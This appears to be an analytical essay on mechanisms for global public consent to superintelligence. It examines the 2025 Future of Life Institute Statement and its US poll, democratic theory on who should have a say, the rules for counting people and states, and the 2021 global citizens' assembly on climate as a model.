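# Global mechanisms of public consent to superintelligence

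## What public consent to superintelligence means

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Many leading AI companies aim to build such systems within the coming decade.

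The second condition gives the public a kind of veto over the technology, but the text doesn't specify which public. It could be the citizens of the country where a company trains the system, the citizens of all democracies, or all of humanity. One proposal includes all of humanity because the consequences would reach everyone. It would put the question to them through a global citizens' assembly, coordinated polls in many countries, or votes of the United Nations General Assembly. Whether any of these could produce consent depends on what consent is and how it differs from the support that an opinion poll measures.

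### The Statement and its poll

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, released the Statement on 22 October 2025. Its newsletter that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the number of signatures at almost 65,000. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who are on opposite sides of American politics. The signatures show how wide the coalition is, but they cannot show public buy-in, since people chose for themselves whether to sign and the total is about one in 115,000 of the world's population.

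The signatories do not all describe the appeal in the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release, now dated March 2026 on the institute's website, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers the first condition but omits the second. In the same release, Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say".

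Critics objected to the statement's loose wording within days. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, recounts an exchange between Dean Ball, a critic, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", since enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His analogy is a fair defence of starting a ban with vague terms, but it helps less with ending one, because a ban that lapses when the public is bought in needs somebody who can tell when that has happened. One of the blog's readers suspected that it never would, and doubted that any technology from fire to the cellphone had met both conditions.

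Lawmakers have since taken up the call for a ban without settling what public consent means. A draft Senate bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement, including its condition of public buy-in, as the view of technology leaders. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Their published summary contains no provision for lifting the ban if the public changes its mind. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction risk. It has no clause on public consent either, so Parliament could repeal the ban like any other law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

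The institute did release a poll of public opinion with the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the sample to match the national population (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI", the poll's term for systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples of what such systems could do, such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations, and mentioned both the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear.

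The firm then grouped people by how they thought the development of such AI should proceed. Transformer's news report *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the largest group down into the two answers it combines. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults | Bryson Gillette's label |
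|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Not bought in |
| Develop it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | Not bought in |
| Mixed or unclear | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% (by subtraction) | Bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | Bought in |

The headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two rows. The press release presents it as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement on safety, yet nearly half of these people chose "never", and no scientific consensus would satisfy them. Neither answer makes development wait for public support, so the poll did not test the Statement's second condition at all. The 5% also needs care. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) it stands for support for "the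 status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the answer that respondents chose was "as quickly as possible". Someone content with normal business processes might also be content with the status quo, and that person is missing from the 5%. (A separate question, on an immediate pause until developers prove safety, happened to draw 64% as well.)

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in the press release that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did". However, the institute polled only Americans, and its poll cannot substitute for those conducted in other countries.

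### Consent, approval and authorisation

Consent is permission, given knowingly and freely, that changes what others may do. For example, when a patient who knows the risks and could refuse agrees to an operation, the surgeon may do something that would otherwise be an assault.

Suppose the hospital instead surveys its patients and finds that 90% think well of the operation. The survey is good evidence of opinion, but it does not entitle the surgeon to operate on anybody, because even the 90% have not agreed to undergo the procedure. The hospital might also consult its patients by inviting comments on its plans, but it would remain free to go ahead whatever they wrote. Or the legislature might license the procedure. This is authorisation by a representative body, whose members have a mandate to decide for others. It makes the operation lawful, but each patient still has to agree before the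 surgeon starts.

Public consent differs from medical consent because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. If everyone had a veto, one person could block the technology for all. The public can therefore consent only under a rule that lets those who agree commit those who refuse, and people can dispute that rule as well as its result.

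By this standard, the American poll measured approval rather than consent, because respondents could express dislike of superhuman AI but their answers gave them no power to refuse it. Of those polled, 67% expected somebody to develop it anyway, while 23% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it.

The word "buy-in" blurs the distinction, since it can also mean that people have accepted a plan that others made. According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI" or people would not allow it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) A successful sales campaign could produce strong buy-in in a poll, but it would produce consent only if people also had accurate information and a real chance to refuse. In its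 press release, the institute complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", which is a more demanding standard than buy-in.

People also have to know what they are consenting to, and definitions of superintelligence differ. The press release refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a looser test than the Statement's "essentially all". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, has a still lower threshold. It would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to disempower humanity. ControlAI's bill makes no comparison with human ability and defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch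 Amendment* uses another definition, based on escape from human oversight and the power to "upend international stability".

These differences would matter in a vote. A system that matches but does not surpass skilled people at a wide range of work could fall under the American bill but not the Statement. A public that had agreed to such a system would not have agreed to one that surpasses them.

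### Four questions for any mechanism

Anyone seeking public consent has to decide whom to count, how to ask them, what result amounts to consent, and whom the result binds.

The choice of whom to count can decide the outcome before anyone votes, and writers on the subject shift between different publics. Lazar and Pascal, in a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, appeal to "the affected public" and then ask whether the pursuit of AGI is an aim that "democracies should allow", although the affected public includes billions of people who do not live in democracies. Senator Bernie Sanders, in his office's announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". The bill would give Americans a new federal agency, while offering everyone else a policy of seeking international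 agreements.

The question of how to ask covers the wording, the information people receive beforehand, and their freedom to answer honestly. In the American poll, Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This gap seems to support informing people before asking them. However, what counts as being informed is debatable, because people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were over-represented among the bought-in, and whoever writes the briefing has some power over the answer.

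The Statement asks for "strong" buy-in but gives no figure. The poll shows that the choice of threshold could decide the outcome. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and the 34% who were waiting for this all said yes, they and the 16% already in favor would make up half of American adults. That might narrowly pass or narrowly fail a simple majority rule. If the whole ambiguous group also said yes, support would reach 66%, which would narrowly fail a two-thirds rule. The 30% opposed on any terms would remain. These sums assume that people would later do what their 2025 answers implied, which is generous.

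The last decision is whom the result binds. A patient's refusal binds the surgeon because courts enforce it, while a poll binds nobody. A national law binds only those within its jurisdiction. Under ControlAI's bill, a person commits no offence through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so the bill also obliges the government to seek a worldwide agreement. A global "no" would need some similar way to become law in each country where a company could build the system.

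Consent can ordinarily be withdrawn. A patient can change their mind on the way to the operating theatre, but not after an organ has been removed. Superintelligence may have a similar point of no return, since loss of human control is a risk cited in the Statement. The Sanders–Casar bill would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which would work only if people were still able to destroy it. Because they might not be, a single vote far in advance is a poor form of consent, and it would be safer to ask the public again before each major step, while stopping is still possible.

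Two of the proposal's three mechanisms would consult people directly, and the third would consult governments. A global citizens' assembly would bring together ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the world's population, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Coordinated polls would put the same question to a representative sample in each of many countries at about the same time. A UN General Assembly resolution would give one vote to each of the 193 member states, though on most matters such resolutions are only recommendations. Because governments cast these votes, a resolution could at most provide authorisation on the people's behalf.

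A government's authorisation of superintelligence on its people's behalf is weakest in authoritarian states, meaning those where people cannot remove the government through free and fair elections. Voters in a democracy can punish a government that said yes in their name and elect another to say no. People in an authoritarian state cannot, and they may also be at risk if they tell a pollster or a citizens' assembly what they think, in which case their agreement is not free. Even if people worldwide honestly said no, that might restrain only the countries whose citizens can force their leaders to respect it.

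## Why consent might have to be global, and how to count it

The case for asking all of humanity, rather than the citizens of one country, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People exposed to a grave risk have a claim to a say in whether others impose it on them.
2. The risks of superintelligence cross borders.
3. National procedures exclude most of the people exposed.
4. Therefore, consent to superintelligence must be global.

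The premise about borders is strongest for human extinction, the worst outcome, which would spare no country. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but many put the chance that AI will cause it at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary. In a world of 8.2 billion people, even a 1% chance means an expected 82 million deaths. Other effects are easier to contain. For example, each country can decide for itself how to support workers whom AI replaces. The premise therefore supports a global say in whether anybody builds superintelligence, but not in every national policy on AI.

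A national procedure for consent would leave out most of humanity. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey of democracy worldwide, lists the population of the United States as 343 million. Even a perfectly run American referendum would therefore leave out about 96% of humanity, and adding China's 1.4 billion people would still leave out almost four-fifths. Foreigners have an indirect voice, because their governments can object or negotiate a treaty, but a Kenyan voter cannot remove an American president who ignores Kenya's objections.

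Political theorists most dispute the remaining premise, that exposure to a risk gives people a claim to a say.

### The all-affected principle and its rivals

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the principle its most ambitious defence in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007).

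Goodin starts from the problem that a democracy cannot settle by vote who belongs to its electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on that. The electorate therefore needs some other basis. Most countries use territory, and Goodin thinks this made sense because neighbours' interests are closely linked. But if linked interests are the reason for including people, then people whose interests are linked should be included wherever they live.

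"Affected" should cover everyone whom any of the options might affect, not only the people whose lives the decision actually changes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) illustrates why with a choice between approving a project and doing nothing. Suppose that approval would change only Anna's situation and doing nothing would change only Ben's. If only the person actually affected could vote, nobody could tell which of them that was until the vote was over. But choosing which options to consider is also a decision, and any dollar or hour spent on one thing could go to another, so almost anyone might be affected. Goodin concludes that an ideal democracy would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

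He accepts that this is impractical, and suggests as a second-best that international law should let people claim compensation for harm caused by other countries' decisions. That might work for pollution or lost trade, but it would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Many theorists think Goodin's conclusion shows that the principle is flawed. Andrić (2020) points out in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that the conclusion clashes with the common judgement that foreigners living abroad should not vote in a country's elections. *Thesis Proposal Review*, an abstract from the Australian National University, has a simpler counterexample. If Sherlock bets £500 that Mary will accept a marriage proposal, her answer affects him, but he has no right to a say in it.

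The argument about superintelligence can survive these objections because it needs a much weaker principle than Goodin's. It concerns a danger to people's lives that they did not bring on themselves by placing a bet. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version that covers only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. A state that hosts a leading AI company can allow or forbid the training of a superintelligent system, and many scientists have warned of what might follow, so foreigners would qualify under this version too. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) goes further and suggests that AI in general should arguably be under democratic control, since it affects everyone.

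A harder objection is that danger gives people a claim to protection, not to a vote. Ben Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* (2012) that theorists should ask what anyone may permissibly do, instead of who gets to decide. A tenant whose neighbour wants to store explosives in the cellar would want a law against it, not just one vote among all the residents. On this view, a state could ban superintelligence without asking the world, and no vote could properly lift the ban while the danger remained. That fits the Statement's condition on safety better than its condition on public buy-in. This view leaves less for a vote to settle, but even if scientists agreed that a system was controllable, people might reasonably refuse the remaining risk, or the upheaval in their work and politics.

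The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to a decision's authority should have a say in it. Andrić distinguishes a version based on being legally bound from one based on exposure to state coercion. Both seem to explain why a resident foreigner has a better claim to vote than someone who has never visited the country.

The legal version has the odd result that building superintelligence without a global vote would be easier to justify than banning it worldwide without one. An American law that lets a company build the technology binds nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans would have no claim to vote on the law even if the system might kill them. They would have a claim to vote on a worldwide ban, because it would bind them.

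Goodin replies that the all-subjected principle also extends worldwide. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he notes that states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency, for piracy and for terrorism, so anyone on earth is subject to such laws. Andrić answers that states could stop making these laws, whereas on Goodin's own principle they would have a duty to include everyone even if they made no laws at all. Andrić's answer convincingly defends the all-subjected principle against the charge that it includes too many people, but it does not help people whom a foreign decision endangers without binding them.

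Andrić nevertheless rejects the all-subjected principle, using an invented case. To save trouble, a country called Lazyland adopts whatever traffic laws its neighbour Bureaucracia makes. Lazyland's people are then bound by Bureaucracia's speed limit but have no claim to vote on it, because they chose the arrangement themselves. Similarly, if each country freely adopted a ban on superintelligence, the ban would not need a world vote to be legitimate. Permission to build superintelligence is different, because other countries would be exposed to the result whether or not they had also permitted it.

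Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would unite the two principles. The version of the subjection principle based on coercion can also support global inclusion, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to coerce people anywhere, as might a system that had escaped control. This stretches the principle from the power a state has now to the power it may be about to create, but it is hard to see why someone who cares about coercion should wait until that power exists.

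### Dahl's doubts about democracy beyond the state

Even if everyone has a claim to a say, there may be no democratic way to give them one. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He saw such bodies as systems of bargaining among officials, too remote for ordinary citizens to control. In a reply in the same book, *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist found his pessimism convincing and added that member states differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. It is then unclear what governing an international organisation democratically would mean.

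The political theorist Sarah Song also defends keeping the electorate within state borders, on democratic grounds. She argues that people who decide things together need to be political equals and to have some solidarity with one another, and that existing states are better placed than the world as a whole to provide both.

One reply is that a global decision on superintelligence would require much less than a world government. Goodin's chapter proposes an upper tier of government that would handle only matters that countries and towns cannot or will not deal with. Whether to build superintelligence is a strong candidate, because no country's own laws can protect it from a system that another country builds. Still, somebody would have to write the question, count the answers and enforce the result, and Dahl's doubts would apply to them. Local deliberation could bring the decision closer to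 citizens, but the results would still have to be combined.

Another reply is that a global procedure may be a poor democracy, but the alternative for a person in Nairobi or Lima is to have no control at all over a decision made by foreign companies and governments. Dahl's argument is a good reason to be modest about what a global vote would achieve, but a weaker reason to leave people out.

Goodin's chapter points to a problem with a single global vote. He thinks "one person, one vote" is fair when a body deals with many subjects, because people who have little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. A body with a single purpose lacks this balance, so there is an argument for giving more votes to those with more to lose. The stakes in superintelligence are equal in that everyone has one life, but they differ in other ways. A person with an incurable disease may gain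 more from a cure than a healthy person, and a country that owned the system would probably profit more than one that did not. But Goodin warns that people asked to state their own stakes would exaggerate them to get more votes. Equal votes are therefore the practical choice, even though they ignore real differences.

### A veto for each person, or a majority

A claim to a say could mean a personal veto, like the one a patient has over their own treatment, or a share in a collective decision. With 8.2 billion people, a veto would make permission unobtainable. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of everyone else, eight people would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody did would be about 0.03%. Actual opposition is far higher, as 30% of the Americans polled in 2025 chose "never". Young children could not give informed consent, and if their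 parents answered for them, some people would already be deciding for others.

A universal veto would also favour the status quo. People who hope that superintelligence will cure their illness have an interest in the outcome too, and if they could veto a prohibition, nobody could ever impose one. Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only harms create a right to take part, so a ban that leaves a sick person no worse off would not give them a veto. Under Goodin's version, anyone who could benefit from a decision also has a right to take part. The difference matters here because, if the hoped-for cures are real, some sick people would die because of a delay.

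Majority rule makes permission possible, but it exposes the losing side to the risk without its consent. If everyone could vote and 60% of the world said yes, about 3.3 billion people would face a risk they had refused. Requiring a two-thirds majority would lower that number to at most 2.7 billion, and requiring 90% would lower it to at most 820 million.

Democracies often outvote minorities, even on decisions that expose them to serious risks, such as going to war or building nuclear power stations. The usual defence is that a minority can win a later vote and reverse the decision, and that rights protect it in the meantime. Neither protection is reliable for decisions about superintelligence. Nobody can reverse an extinction, and if a majority's authority stops at certain individual rights, as Goodin's chapter accepts, the right not to be killed is an obvious one to include.

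Counting everybody can also mean that the people with most at stake are outvoted. Goodin argues that including people whom a decision does not affect does no harm, because they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside a million unaffected people. He objects that in real life the million would vote on prejudices or mistaken ideas about their interests, which do not cancel out. Goodin's defence is weak even if they do vote at random. In a million coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 1,000, and random votes would defeat a unanimous bloc of 1,000 in about one case in six. Extinction would affect everybody, but many people may have no settled view on superintelligence, and their guesses could decide a close vote.

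Public consent therefore has to be a collective decision. A higher threshold would reduce the number of people exposed to the risk against their will, but there would still be some. The Statement's other condition may protect this minority best, because evidence that the system is safe would lower the risk imposed on them.

### Counting people and counting states

A collective decision needs a rule for counting, and different rules can produce opposite results. Suppose three countries make up the world and vote on whether to lift a ban on superintelligence.

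| Country | Population | Share saying yes | People saying yes | Country's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 million | 40% | 560 million | No |
| B | 340 million | 60% | 204 million | Yes |
| C | 10 million | 90% | 9 million | Yes |
| Total | 1,750 million | 44% | 773 million | Yes, by two to one |

Only 773 million of the 1,750 million people agree, so the answer is no if each person counts equally. It is yes if each state gets one vote, as under the UN's rule, but then a person in C has 140 times the weight of a person in A.

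If people should have a say because they are exposed to a risk, the natural rule is to count people, since a person in A has as much to lose as a person in C. Counting states stops a few very large countries from deciding for all the rest, and it records the position of the governments that would have to enforce the result. These are good reasons to give states some role, but they don't make the agreement of 213 million people in B and C count as the world's consent when 977 million people refused.

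A compromise is to require a majority of both people and states. Switzerland has such a rule for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In the example, the ban would stay because the yes side has a majority of states but not of people.

The double rule does not protect every country from being outvoted. If support in A rose from 40% to 48%, total support would reach 885 million, just over half, and the ban would end although most people in A still opposed ending it. The rule would also leave small countries with a lot of power. If 60% of A, 40% of B and 49% of C said yes, about 56% of all people would be in favour, but only one of the three states would have a majority in favour. Just over 100,000 people changing their minds in C would then reverse the outcome for all 1,750 million.

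Requiring two majorities also makes the wording of the question very important. If people in the original example are asked whether to keep the ban, 56% say yes but only one state does, so this proposal fails too. Neither lifting the ban nor keeping it can win both majorities, so the result depends on what happens when a proposal fails. The Statement resolves this by keeping the prohibition in place until the public supports lifting it. But no such prohibition exists yet, and a government that wanted to impose one could face the same demand for two majorities.

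### Leaving out people in autocracies

The choice between counting persons and counting states matters even more when the organisers of a vote have to decide what to do about countries that are not democratic. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but 74% of humanity, or about 6 billion people, live in autocracies and 26%, or 2.2 billion, in democracies. They give more weight to the population figures because they do not think that progress in a small country such as the Seychelles makes up for decline in India.

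They count 2.3 billion people in closed autocracies, such as China, and 3.8 billion in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards. Those standards cover freedom of speech, the media and association as well as the vote itself, so a government in this category may still be at some risk of losing an election. The exact share also depends on how a few large countries are classed. India, which they class as an electoral autocracy, has 1.4 billion people, according to Our World in Data. Counting it as a democracy would raise the democratic share from 26% to about 44%, but most people would still live in autocracies.

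A vote held only in democracies would exclude roughly half the world's states but three-quarters of its people. If everyone in those democracies said yes, 26% of humanity would have agreed, and a bare majority would be about 13%. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would make up almost 16% of those counted. The organisers could fairly claim to speak for people in democracies, but not for the world as a whole.

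In the three-country example, leaving out A would reverse the result. If A is an autocracy and only B and C take part, 213 million of the remaining 350 million people, or 61%, say yes. Both states also agree, so the proposal passes even under the rule that requires a majority of both people and states. Yet no one's opinion has changed, and the yes votes come from only 12% of the three countries' people.

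There is a reasonable case for excluding autocratic governments, because their people did not freely authorise them to answer. But that is no reason to exclude the people themselves, who are as exposed to superintelligence as anyone else and already have less say at home. Including them is useful only if they can answer honestly, and A's 40% might only reflect what its people dared to say.

If organisers could not reach these people, a vote of all democracies would not necessarily be the next best thing to a vote of the world. Lagerspetz argues that when a decision cannot be made by everyone it affects, it does not follow that the largest available subgroup should make it, because the obstacles that ruled out the whole group may also count against the subgroup. A vote of democracies would include more people than an American one, but the other 6 billion would still have someone else decide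 on a risk to their lives.

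## The 2021 global citizens' assembly on climate

The first global citizens' assembly met online in late 2021 and brought together ordinary people from democracies and autocracies. Its 99 members discussed how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", and sent a declaration to COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. A coalition of civil-society groups ran the assembly, and no government or international body had asked for it. An assembly on superintelligence would face the same practical problems, from finding the members to getting people in power to listen.

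### Choosing 100 people by lottery

Sortition, or selection by lottery, prevents organisers from choosing an assembly's members and enthusiasts from appointing themselves. A national assembly can draw from an electoral roll or a census, but no such list covers the world, and national lists tend to miss refugees, nomads and homeless people. The organisers of the global assembly therefore drew locations by lottery, then drew people from those locations.

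Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how the assembly's members were selected. A computer drew 100 points on the globe from a NASA database of population density, with crowded areas more likely to be drawn. The organisers then looked for a community organisation, such as a library, sports club or faith group, as close as possible to each point to act as host. The hosts were to find candidates mostly by talking to people in the street and knocking on doors, because other methods could miss people without a mobile phone or a formal address. The organisers recommended four to six candidates for each point, and the full pool was 675. A second lottery then selected one person for each point so that the group mirrored the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

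*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the assembly and compares the people selected with the world's population. Its age figures leave out children under 15.

| Trait | World | People selected |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
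| Left school at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Thinks climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Does not think so | 33.1% | 32% |

The match is close, except that people with long schooling are overrepresented. Geographic representation depended more on luck. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States and four in Indonesia. None fell in Japan or Mexico, which each have more than 100 million people, but one fell in Singapore, which has 0.07% of the world's population. Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change affects most, also had no members.

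A more serious weakness was that the steps between the two lotteries were not random. After the computer drew a point, a host had to approach people nearby, and those who agreed entered the second draw. The organisers' rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, but many hosts could not comply. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and a host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some hosts turned to relatives of friends or acquaintances, and some members described their hosts as friends.

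Curato and colleagues suggest that in a community where everybody knows everybody, the rule may be unrealistic rather than the recruitment unfair. That is a reasonable defence of the hosts, but the bias remains. If all six candidates come from the host's social circle, the person selected will too, even if the final draw is random. People who know a community organisation may also trust this kind of project more readily than their neighbours do, and a table of ages and years of schooling would not show that difference.

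### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, from 7 October to 18 December. One of the 100 places was never filled, and 98 of the 99 people who started finished, according to Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' summary report. Members spent most of each three-hour session in groups of four to six, with a facilitator and a notetaker, and met as a whole on Saturdays. About 64% needed an interpreter. The hosts arranged internet access, lent equipment and explained the material. Each member received $600, or about $9 an hour.

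A committee of nine experts chose the question and the speakers and produced an information booklet. The members spent the first two weeks learning about climate science and governance, then began to draft. According to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), editors combined the notes from all the groups into statements, and members voted to approve or reject each one, or abstained, and explained their vote. A statement passed if it won a simple majority. If it failed, the editors rewrote it to take account of the objections and the members voted again. Any statement that still lacked a majority when time ran out was not adopted.

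Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021) records that members approved an interim text on 30 October, two days before its presentation in Glasgow, and the final version on 18 December. The declaration calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement and share the burden according to each country's means and past emissions. It proposes adding a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and addressing ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, in law. It also calls for climate education, support for poorer countries as they change their energy supply, and a larger say for the people climate change affects most.

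Participedia puts the funding at nearly $1 million. It came from the UK branch of the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, the Climate Emergency Collaboration Group, the European Climate Foundation, One Project and the Scottish Government. That is about $10,000 per member, 6% of which went to the member. The true cost was higher, because volunteers did some of the work, including translation. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a global assembly on superintelligence.

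### Who shaped the discussion

Curato and colleagues based their evaluation on 48 in-depth interviews (their appendix counts 63), surveys before, during and after the assembly, direct observation, and a sample of transcripts. None of them had designed the assembly or made decisions for it, but Nicole Curato chaired one of its advisory committees, her research centre was a founding partner, and another evaluator had served as a notetaker. They interviewed only 13 members, months after the event, and deliberately chose people in difficult circumstances. Their evidence therefore shows what could go wrong for a member better than it shows how often it did.

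The evaluators found that the assembly's members were more varied than the views they expressed. About a third of those selected had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators heard no climate denial in the discussions. They also heard little about adapting to a warmer climate and no deep criticism of capitalism. In most statements, members assumed that existing political and economic systems could solve the problem.

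The expert committee may be part of the explanation. It had decided to focus on what people could do within five years, which sidelined proposals to give up economic growth. The views missing from its meetings were largely the same ones missing from the members' discussions, though the evaluators only conjecture that the two are linked. Another possible explanation is that the recruitment question did not measure much, since many members felt they knew too little about climate change to answer it properly.

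The same thing could happen more easily with superintelligence. If a committee asked how to develop it safely, members would have no obvious opening to argue that nobody should develop it, although many of the Americans polled in 2025 held that view. A committee of firm opponents could narrow the discussion just as much in the opposite direction.

Members relied heavily on the experts. Many compared the assembly to a classroom, with the facilitator as teacher. Most experts spoke in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them. One member from Central Africa trusted answers only from the experts and facilitators. A facilitator noticed that people often paraphrased the booklet when asked what they thought. Members learned a great deal, and 97% of those who answered the survey called the experience very or quite valuable. However, the evaluators saw only a few moments of real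 deliberation, in which members weighed up what the experts had told them.

Language differences made deliberation harder. The organisers ran the assembly in English, and the interpreters varied in quality. An interpreter might have to condense a long personal story into a single sentence. One South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a woman's interpreter gave opinions she had not expressed. English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate some conversations.

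Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. One member could join from a laptop at home, while another had to borrow a generator or travel to a town with a working connection. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then went back to work a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the interpreter to come to their home so that they would not break the curfew. Equal pay did not make up for these differences, since some members spent their $600 on equipment or a safe place to connect.

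About 85% of members came from outside the rich countries of Europe, North America and elsewhere, but six of the ten people who took the main decisions were based in Europe. The regional coordinators who recruited and supported the hosts could pass on complaints but had little say in those decisions. No independent board oversaw the organisers, and the evaluators learned of isolated cases in which members did not receive their money. In an assembly on a subject as contested as superintelligence, people who disliked the outcome would quickly ask who had picked the experts and written the question, and they would need somewhere to take a complaint.

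### Members from authoritarian states

China had 18 of the 100 places, in line with its 18.2% share of the world's population. Russia had two places, and Iran, Egypt, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan had one each. All ten were authoritarian states in 2021, so at least 28 places were for people from authoritarian states. Only one place in the assembly stayed empty, so at least 27 of these people took part, including 17 or 18 from China.

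The total is cautious, because Curato and colleagues do not sort the countries by type of government and the classification of several others is arguable. Also counting India as an autocracy would bring it to 46. On any of these counts, the organisers showed that a global assembly can reach people whom a vote among democracies would leave out.

In China, an organisation called Shimmer coordinated the local hosts, who recruited the members. Hosts in authoritarian settings told the evaluators it was difficult to approach random people about a political event online. This may have affected who joined as well as how many, since the people most afraid of the authorities had the most reason to decline. Filling the quotas for age and schooling would not ensure that they were included.

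Coordinators under authoritarian governments also had to get legal advice on how to pass money to the hosts, because official recognition of an online activity like this takes at least a year. The organisers drew the locations in the summer and opened the first session in October, so a host who joined after the draw could not have obtained recognition in time. This may have left some hosts in an uncertain legal position.

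The evaluators protected the people they interviewed by giving only their region, interviewing members in their first language without an interpreter, and withholding the names of hired outside interviewers, because a name could have revealed an interviewee's country. They describe no comparable protection inside the assembly, where members spoke on video in front of a facilitator, a notetaker and people from other countries, often with a host or interpreter alongside. Researchers could watch recordings of some sessions later. Nothing in the evaluation indicates that members at political risk could use a false name or stay out of the recordings.

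The surveys were no more private. The questionnaires were in English, and hosts translated them for roughly 60% of the members, so the hosts heard answers that were supposed to be anonymous. Members who were wary of the authorities would probably also have been wary of answering in front of a local organisation that depended on the authorities' tolerance.

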